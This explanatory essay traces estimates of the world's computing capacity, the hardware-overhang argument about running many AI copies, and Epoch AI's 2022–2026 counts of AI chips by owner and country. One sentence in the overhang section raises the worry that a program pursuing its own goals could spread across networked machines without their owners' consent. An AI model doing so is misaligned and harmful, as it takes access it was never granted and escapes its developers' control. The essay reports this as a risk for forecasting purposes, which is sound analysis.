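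5. This was below Hilbert and López's total for 2007. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world's capacity had shrunk, so it raised the lower figure to 2 × 10²⁰.

The final range was 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1 to 7.5 times the 2007 total. Over nine years, this implies growth of 0 to 25 per cent a year. The zero is an artefact of the last step, in which AI Impacts set the lower end of its range equal to the 2007 total. From 1986 to 2007, general-purpose capacity grew by 61 per cent a year and special-purpose capacity by 86 per cent.

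AI Impacts also used its range to estimate how many programs as efficient as a human mind all the world's hardware could have run. The answer was 200 to 1,500 using the median of the published estimates of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and about 50 million using the lowest estimate. The computing power each program would need was far more uncertain than the total available.

### Did growth really slow after 2007?

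AI Impacts was surprised by its result. It suggested that hardware prices might have started falling more slowly, that people might have cut their spending on hardware, or that Hilbert and López might have overestimated the 2007 total.

If the price of $3 per billion FLOP/s is right, growth must have slowed after 2007. If the combined total had kept growing at its 1986 to 2007 average of about 81 per cent a year, it would have passed 2 × 10²² by 2015. Hardware on that scale would have cost more than $20 trillion a year, over a quarter of world output.

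But either AI Impacts' 2015 price or the 2007 total is much too high. At that price, the GPUs in Hilbert and López's count would have cost about $180 billion a year. One of the market estimates that AI Impacts cited put the entire computer hardware market at $193 billion in 2009, and GPUs were a small part of it. The mismatch is worse if chips were more expensive in 2007 than in 2015. AI Impacts, however, saw no conflict between the 2007 total and the economic data of the time.

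The price AI Impacts used is the more likely source of the error. Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 970, a graphics card for games, at $329 in 2014. Its peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic was about 3.5 trillion FLOP/s, so it cost roughly 9 cents per billion FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the price AI Impacts used. Using 9 cents would also give a poor estimate, because most hardware spending goes on things other than graphics chips. The method needs an average price across everything people bought, and nobody had one. AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date and warned that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

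The difference in units adds to the uncertainty. Hilbert and López's total is in instructions and AI Impacts' is in FLOP, and AI Impacts treated the two units as about equal. Most of the 2007 total came from GPU ratings in FLOP/s, so the comparison depends on the factor Hilbert and López used to convert them to instructions. A tenfold error in either total, whatever its cause, could raise the upper growth rate from 25 per cent a year to 62 per cent, about the earlier rate for general-purpose computers. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that total capacity stopped growing quickly.

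A later inventory using the same method would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have made one. Hilbert's *Information & Communication Quantity* extended Hilbert and López's estimates of storage and communication to 2014, but their computing estimates have not been updated. The closest work, *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (Pinto, Brockway and colleagues, 2026), covers desktops, laptops, servers, supercomputers and smartphones from 1975 to 2022. It estimates how much information these machines processed each year, not how much they could have processed, and does not evaluate AI or cryptocurrency.

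Their figure for 2007 is about ten times what Hilbert and López's data imply. Unlike Hilbert and López, they assumed that servers run all day instead of eight hours, counted office computers separately from home ones, and rated the average machine about five times as fast. The difference in speed is partly because Hilbert and López's speed data ended in 2006 and Hilbert and López extended the data in a straight line. If Hilbert and López's estimate for ordinary computers is wrong, it is probably too low. That hardly affects the combined total, because ordinary computers made up only 3 per cent of it.

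The slowdown looks real for ordinary computers. Pinto and colleagues found that the information processed grew by an average of about 75 per cent a year over the whole period, but by only a little over 28 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising between 2003 and 2005, and the energy efficiency of personal computers improved more slowly from about 2000. None of this shows what happened to GPUs, which held more than 90 per cent of the capacity in 2007. Epoch AI's totals for AI chips since 2022 cover a much narrower set of machines, so they cannot simply be joined onto Hilbert and López's series to fill the gap.

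## The prediction that hardware would be plentiful when advanced AI arrived, 2010 to 2024

*Measuring hardware overhang* found that home computers of the mid-1990s were fast enough for champion-level chess, but nobody had yet written the program. In 2010 Carl Shulman, of a nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg concluded that if the software for human-level AI also lagged behind the hardware, there would be enough hardware to run many copies at once. If the software came early, they expected hardware to be scarce and the change more gradual.

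### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with an argument that several AI researchers had already made:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of the human brain will become inexpensive within several decades.
2. Once such power is inexpensive, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
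3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of Sandberg's talk, used slightly different dates and added an intelligence explosion by 2070, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and the explosion moderately so. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it.

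Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if these critics were right and if they were wrong. They assumed that more hardware makes a finished AI more effective, because the AI can run faster, in a larger version or as more copies.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, so that researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a machine that can run it. They will build the AI as soon as they can afford to, on something like the largest supercomputer of the day. That leaves little computing power for a second copy, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware does.

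If software is the bottleneck, hardware becomes powerful enough for advanced AI and keeps improving while researchers look for the right methods. If the price of computing power halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years after a suitable machine first became affordable, the price will have halved ten times. The money that once bought enough hardware to run one copy of the software would then buy enough to run 1,024.

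Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI early, followed by growth at about the pace of hardware, while a pessimist should expect it late, followed by a sudden jump. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently that it would arrive both late and smoothly.

The argument is conditional, and comparing computers with brains does not settle which case applies. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* put the published estimates of the brain's computing power between 3 × 10¹³ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about thirty times the lowest estimate, but matching the highest would take about ten billion H100s.

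### From the argument to "hardware overhang"

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, traced the term "hardware overhang" to Shulman and Sandberg and to a 2008 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, emphasised that if software was the bottleneck, the first human-level AI might run much faster than a person thinks. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, focused on the number of AIs, which they expected could be copied onto existing computers until they outnumbered people.

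In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included hardware overhang in his account of how quickly AI might improve after reaching human level. He modeled the rate of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can improve its AI by buying more machines, without having to discover anything.

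AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for them is developed. A large number of these systems would then probably exist soon after the first. If the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, the first system would be very expensive and such systems would stay rare.

Copying matters so much in these forecasts because people take a long time to train. Sotala noted that a child typically needs two to three decades before doing productive work, and that raising one in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a program is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Any skill one copy learns is also available to every later copy. Sotala cited the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until a copy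 earned no more than its hardware cost. On that view, the number of copies depends on the price of computing and the value of the work, as well as on how many machines exist.

These authors were mostly thinking of hardware that an AI's owner could buy or rent. A related worry is that a program pursuing its own goals could spread across connected machines without their owners' consent and so gain access to more hardware than its developer had.

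Some people later used the idea as a reason to develop AI quickly. They reasoned that no backlog of unused hardware can build up if developers always use much of the world's hardware for the smartest AI available. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rejects this reasoning on the grounds that intelligence probably has thresholds. Apes evolved into humans gradually, but the consequences were not gradual, so avoiding a backlog would not guarantee gradual change.

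### Would anyone leave so much hardware unused?

If more hardware makes an AI better and hardware is cheap, its developers should already be using a lot of it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of the available hardware. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, made the same point and added that an overhang is a one-off gain in any case.

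Another participant replied that extra hardware might be useless until researchers found the right method, but acknowledged that this leaves someone to explain why the method works so suddenly. The objection is persuasive for a well-funded project. It is weaker for the world as a whole, because AI Impacts' definition requires only that owners can divert their hardware to the new system, as when a data centre running one model switches to a better one.

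### Does better hardware produce better software?

Sandberg conceded that in many fields the link between hardware and AI performance was "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sotala cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000.

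This evidence undermines the forecast of human-level AI before 2060, but not the prediction of an overhang. If more hardware does little to help people develop the software, hardware can accumulate for decades before anyone finds the right methods.

Language models later provided evidence for a stronger link between computing power and capability. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, trained with more computing power. Yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

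### Serial bottlenecks

Sandberg explained the weak link by arguing that AI research has to proceed in sequence. Researchers must wait for one experiment's results before designing the next, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. A post in *Superintelligence 6* gave a small example from renewable energy. Rich countries' funding for it rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress in the technology showed surprisingly little response.

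If this is right, it also limits what an overhang could do. The bottleneck that delays the software would still be there when a million copies of the AI started doing research. Sotala used Amdahl's law to describe such limits. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers or processors, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90 per cent of the work can be divided among copies, 1,000 copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. Running each copy faster would speed up the thinking in the remaining tenth, but not an experiment that takes a fixed time. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but more copies could also take on more projects, even if none finished sooner.

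Sandberg later listed seven possible bottlenecks, including experiments, investment and the supply of hardware. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that none was likely to matter much.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questioned whether such growth could last. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argued that claims of such extreme growth need correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model of the time extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026.

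Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and they kept Moore's law going by spending far more money and labour on research.

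Forethought replies that AI systems could supply the extra labour themselves. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, its developers could use the chips they already have to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* represents the combined effect of more labour and scarcer ideas with a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but if *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the additional researchers can make up for it.

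Forethought estimated this balance from measurements of how quickly developers had cut the computing power that language models need. Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The number of tokens a dollar bought doubled about every 3.6 months, though that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running models. It judged that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which would put *r* above 1.

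That is a serious answer to Thorstad but not a decisive one. Researchers had more hardware for experiments each year during the period measured, whereas Forethought's scenario holds hardware fixed. Forethought itself lists limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model as major obstacles, though it thinks developers could work around both.

Thorstad's objection is about how much more intelligent AI systems would become. Even if he is right, a hardware overhang could allow many human-level systems to run at once.

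### What happened with language models

Language models arrived through large increases in computing power. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which summarises a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts GPT-2's training at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4's, about four years later, at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This 2,000- to 10,000-fold increase came partly from better chips and partly from larger budgets. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 10 to 100. Language models fit the case in which hardware is the bottleneck much better than chess does.

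Even so, GPT-4 was not at the limit of what the richest companies could pay for. The training estimate that Our World in Data reported for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 24 to 118 times as high as the estimates for GPT-4. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post about the term's many conflicting meanings, the preferred definition is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By that definition there was an overhang when GPT-4 appeared, because the money and chips existed to train a bigger model, but the definition does not cover how many copies of GPT-4 could run.

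Sandberg's summary compares the hardware an AI needs to run with the hardware its makers can afford. It does not consider an AI that takes far more computation to create than to run, as a language model does. A common approximation is that training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes 6*ND* FLOP, while writing one token takes 2*N*. The computation spent on training would therefore be enough to write

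6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

Model size cancels out under this approximation, so a larger model trained on the same text has the same ratio. The ratio tends to rise because developers usually train larger models on more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the computation used to train one of them could generate about 45 trillion tokens of output from that model.

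Developers can therefore spend all they can afford on training a model and still have enough chips to run a great many copies when training ends. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case correctly describes how developers build the model, but not how many copies they can run afterwards. As a comment on the AI Impacts blog pointed out, a single training run can produce a model with an ability nobody had before, and anyone with the weights can then run many copies of it.

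### The "extreme compute overhang" of 2024

Aschenbrenner relied on the same difference in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series. He expected companies to have tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, enough to run millions of copies of an automated AI researcher.

In April 2024, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong forum post by a writer using the name devrandom, estimated how many copies of an AI model could run on the cluster that trained it. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 GPU could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, enough to run 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each. The training cluster could therefore run 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies. If the same ratio held for an AI as capable as a person, devrandom argued, its developer could run about a million copies as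 soon as training finished, and together they might amount to a superintelligence.

The most technical objection in the comments was about memory. All copies on a group of chips can share one set of weights, but each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. The commenter imagined a model with 100 trillion weights, about the size of a human brain, in which each copy needed only 1 per cent as much memory as the weights. At 8 bits per weight, that is a terabyte per copy. A million copies would fill the memory of 12.5 million H100s, about 500 times as many chips as Meta's cluster had.

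Memory is tight even in devrandom's own example. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 0.2 gigabytes for each of the 50 copies. If eight H100s share one set of weights, each of 400 copies gets about 1.4 gigabytes. An estimate of 1.2 million copies is therefore plausible for short tasks but too high if each copy must keep a long document or a day's work in memory.

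Another commenter doubted that memory was such a severe limit, because AI companies charged only about three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Chips process input efficiently because they can handle a whole passage at once, so the commenter reasoned that output should be priced much higher if producing it were hundreds of times less efficient. The first commenter answered that these prices were averages over many short requests. Filling GPT-4 Turbo's context of 128,000 tokens cost about $1.25 per request, while 1,000 tokens of output cost about $0.03. The commenter estimated that, at that rate, the model cost about as much as a human programmer for each minute's worth of output.

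Other commenters accepted the number of copies but doubted that they would add up to a superintelligence. They argued that identical copies may share blind spots, and that the world already has eight billion people. One, judging by the models of early 2024, wrote that combining many calls to GPT-4 had brought only small gains, and expected groups of AIs to work like human organisations, which get more done than one person but are not much smarter. devrandom countered that developers could train one copy further and send the update to all the others, which no human organisation can do. Some commenters worried that training for one task would make the copies worse at others. Others replied that large training runs already combine updates from thousands of processors.

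### Observations that would separate the two cases

| What to look at | If hardware is the bottleneck | If software is the bottleneck | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware used to create the first system | Nearly all its makers can afford | Much less than they can afford | A large and growing amount |
| Hardware needed to run one copy | Most of what its makers have | A small share | A small share |
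| Main source of recent gains | More computing power | Better methods | More computing power, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |

The most direct test would be to find the oldest machine that can produce the same ability using the newest methods, as Hippke did for chess. If developers could have trained a model like GPT-4 on the hardware of 2012, software was the bottleneck. For a language model, training and running have to be tested separately, because a machine that could never have trained the model may still be able to run it.

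If other developers soon match a new ability with a hundredth of the computing power, the original methods had a lot of room for improvement, and existing chips can run many more copies of the system than they could on the first day. If the amount of hardware needed falls only as fast as chips improve, that suggests a hardware limit.

Finally, how widely a new ability can be used depends on how much computing power each use takes. As devrandom acknowledged, a group of weaker models might reach human-level ability before any single model does, but each group would need more hardware. If an ability first appears when 10,000 copies work together on one problem, a cluster that can run 1.2 million copies can work on only 120 such problems at once.

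## AI chips and the data centres that hold them, 2006 to 2026

In 2012 three researchers trained the best image-recognition program of the day on two graphics cards made for video games. By the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ownership also changed. Hilbert and López found that almost all general-purpose computing capacity in 2007 was in mass-market machines such as home computers. Five companies now own most of the world's AI chips.

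### From gaming cards to data centres

Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in August 2006, through a service called EC2. A small machine cost 10 cents an hour, and a customer needed only a payment card and an internet connection. Renting let people use more computers than they could afford to buy, but these were ordinary machines, and neural networks gained more from a different kind of chip.

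Graphics processors perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits both drawing images and running neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, used two of them to train AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each card, an Nvidia GTX 580, had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split it across both. Training took five or six days. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The cards had cost about $500 each when new, so a hobbyist with a good gaming PC could have repeated the work once the method was public.

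The amount of hardware needed for leading models then grew much faster than chips improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Each was on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance.

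In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and more than 50 times the performance. Colossus's hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Over the whole period the leading systems became 2.5 times as powerful each year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6× a year.

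Governments and universities fell behind companies, whose share of the total performance in the dataset rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The performance of companies' leading systems grew 2.7× a year, against 1.9× for leading public-sector systems. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of eight over six years.

Computation became much cheaper over the same period, but leading systems became much more expensive because their owners bought many more chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives release prices of $5,700 for Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. The H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, partly because it can work with less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems nevertheless grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

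The largest sites have kept growing since. Epoch AI lists Google's site at Papillion as the record holder in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 (the original Colossus) passed it within weeks, with 100,000, and reached 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle reached about 300,000 that June, and Colossus 2 had roughly 1.2 million in November 2026. The record for computing power has doubled about every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40 per cent more computation from each watt every year, the same rate at which leading chips have become more efficient.

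### How Epoch AI counts the chips

The largest part of the count starts from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue from its data-centre business between February 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of this revenue comes from hardware, and uses the company's comments to investors to divide it between chip models. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, it uses a price range of $25,000 to $32,000, so every $10 billion of revenue from these chips represents about 310,000 to 400,000 of them.

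The average price of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, is uncertain, but about $30,000 fits the evidence better than $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But when Epoch AI split Nvidia's reported revenue between generations, Hopper's share came to about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, which a chief executive is unlikely to round down to 4 million. At about $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million.

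Other designers disclose less, so the method varies:

| Designer | Evidence used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Reported revenue, divided by price | Average prices are uncertain, and some sales include whole servers |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue from TPUs, divided by an estimated price | The price comes from a model of production costs and Broadcom's profit margin |
| Amazon | The company's figure for its Trainium2 chips, and the size of its data centres | Few analysts cover these chips |
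| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of shipments | No revenue model to check them against |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from the annual report | The report combines all product lines |

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon. For the last quarter of 2023, its table gives a 90 per cent interval of 356,000 to 501,000 for sales of Nvidia's H100s and H200s. The interval for Google's TPU v5p is 7,500 to 22,300, a threefold range, and the early entries for Amazon's Trainium have no interval. Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the total, which limits the effect of the weaker estimates on it.

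The count covers chips designed for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards (such as the two that trained AlexNet), chips for self-driving cars, and chips from smaller designers. The totals are therefore a good measure of the hardware that large AI companies compete for, but they miss most of the hardware a person might use to run a small model at home.

### The size of the stock

Quarterly sales of AI chips rose nearly sixfold in a year, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, based on the sum of the entries in the Epoch AI table. H100s and H200s made up 79 per cent of the later figure.

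*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7× to 4.1× for the trend of 3.3× a year since 2022, a period that includes this surge. The rate since 2024, about 2.5× a year, is below that interval. The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting one steady trend to the whole period, so 2.7× is not a lower limit on future growth.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. By July 2026, Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them.

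| Date | AI chips sold to date, H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 million | Sum of quarterly estimates, mostly Nvidia |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | Sum of quarterly estimates, Nvidia and Google |
| End of 2024 | About 7 million | The stock tripled during 2025 |
| End of 2025 | About 20 million | Epoch AI's total |
| September 2026 | About 40 million | Extrapolation, explained below |

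Companies had bought about 20 million individual AI chips by the end of 2025. This figure matches the total in H100e by coincidence. Many older and cheaper chips are slower than an H100, while one of Nvidia's GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Not all of this hardware was running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before a data centre receives them. If chips start running one quarter after the recorded sale, those running at the end of 2025 were the ones sold by September, about 16 million H100e. If the delay is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Epoch AI uses the one-quarter delay as its reference case.

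Two rough calculations give a total of around 40 million H100e sold by September 2026. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and multiplying the 16 million sold by September 2025 by that rate gives 42 million. The second calculation adds later sales to the same 16 million. Companies bought about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and if quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5× a year, they bought about 19 million more over the next three quarters, for a total of 39 million.

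The agreement is only mild support because both calculations depend on the same sales estimates. However, the second calculation is also consistent with Broadcom's TPU shipments. It implies sales of about 8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments came to 2 million that quarter, and a 25% market share is plausible for TPUs.

### A comparison with 2007

Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, the number of H100s that match Hilbert and López's general-purpose total for 2007 is

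6.4 × 10¹⁸ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3,200.

At $25,000 each, these chips would cost about $80 million. By the same calculation, about 99,000 H100s would match the larger 2007 total, which includes graphics processors and other special-purpose chips. Colossus 1 had about that many when it took the record in September 2024.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. At 16 bits an H100 is half as fast, so the number is about 6,500. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion FLOP/s, it is about 96,000. Computers in 2007 mostly worked with numbers of 32 bits or more, so comparisons at lower precision favour the new chips.

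The operations are also of different kinds. Many of a home computer's instructions do no arithmetic, whereas the H100's highest ratings cover only the multiplications and additions of matrix arithmetic. A conventional chess program like Stockfish 8 would benefit very little from an H100. The home computers of 2007 could not have trained a modern language model together because their network links were too slow.

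The comparison still shows how concentrated this kind of hardware has become. In 2007 those 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second were spread over billions of devices, but a company can now put the same nominal capacity in one room.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google had about 5 million and Meta about 2.3 million. Estimates of ownership are less certain than those of sales, because a chip designer's revenue does not show who owns each chip, and data on ownership before 2023 are sparse.

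Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five of them used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
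| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the running total if installation takes one quarter and 51 per cent if it takes two. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half. That is reasonable, but their share would be close to half if many chips were still waiting for power and cabling.

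OpenAI's figure has the best support, because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because one gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, while a gigawatt of the newer GB200 systems provides about 1.2 million H100e.

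Dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices gave a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads. If it does, which Epoch AI considers 10 per cent likely, the true figure could be just over 1 million.

The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on OpenAI, a competitor, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widened its error range because OpenAI might be biased. Evidence from individual sites supports a large total. At New Carlisle in Indiana, Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, mainly or entirely for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

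Even with precise data, a developer's chip total would depend on whether it included the hardware that cloud companies use to run its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and counting the hardware behind those services could change the developers' totals by 10 to 25 per cent. The developer may earn money from that hardware without being able to move it to research.

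Much of the remaining compute is used for things other than leading chatbots. Meta uses large neural networks to select what appears in people's Instagram feeds, and outside estimates from mid-2025 put such systems at about half of the company's AI compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models. Smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and biology research account for some of the rest.

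The leading developers hold a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considered a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. Their growth could not then continue to outpace production.

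Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which makes SpaceXAI's owner both a competitor in AI and one of its suppliers of computing power.

### Where the chips are

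In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because many owners publish nothing, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

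Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports similar estimates based on customs records and domestic production, which do not depend on owners announcing their systems. By these estimates, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's AI cluster data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around 2 million H100e, which is consistent with a share of about 10 per cent. If the upper estimate for smuggling is right, China may have nearly 3 million.

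Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow the construction of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from October 2023, when workers began clearing land. Analysts judged that a building was in use from details such as parked cars and the blur of spinning cooling fans. They estimated the site's power consumption from its cooling equipment and its computing power from the efficiency of Huawei's chips. In August 2026 it had an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent as much as Colossus 2.

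Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 890 for the hardware OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Huawei's hardware therefore needs nearly twice as much electricity for the same nominal computing power. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 exaggerates the gap between the two countries' biggest data centres, because Horinger is not China's largest AI site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly for TikTok's owner ByteDance, with an estimated 108,000 H100e in December 2026. The site could have 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027, which would still be less than a third of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

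Most countries have no large AI data centre. In 2025, University of Oxford researchers surveyed the major cloud companies and found AI data centres in only about 30 countries, roughly one in six, with very few in Africa or South America. A survey of cloud companies can miss private and government systems, but including them would probably not change the finding much.

A country without a data centre may still have access to AI. Pilz and colleagues note that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because many systems are available over the network. A business in Nairobi can rent chips in Europe or send questions to a model in the United States. But the business then depends on a foreign company being willing to serve it and on the laws of the country where the chips are.

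### Is AI hardware ubiquitous?

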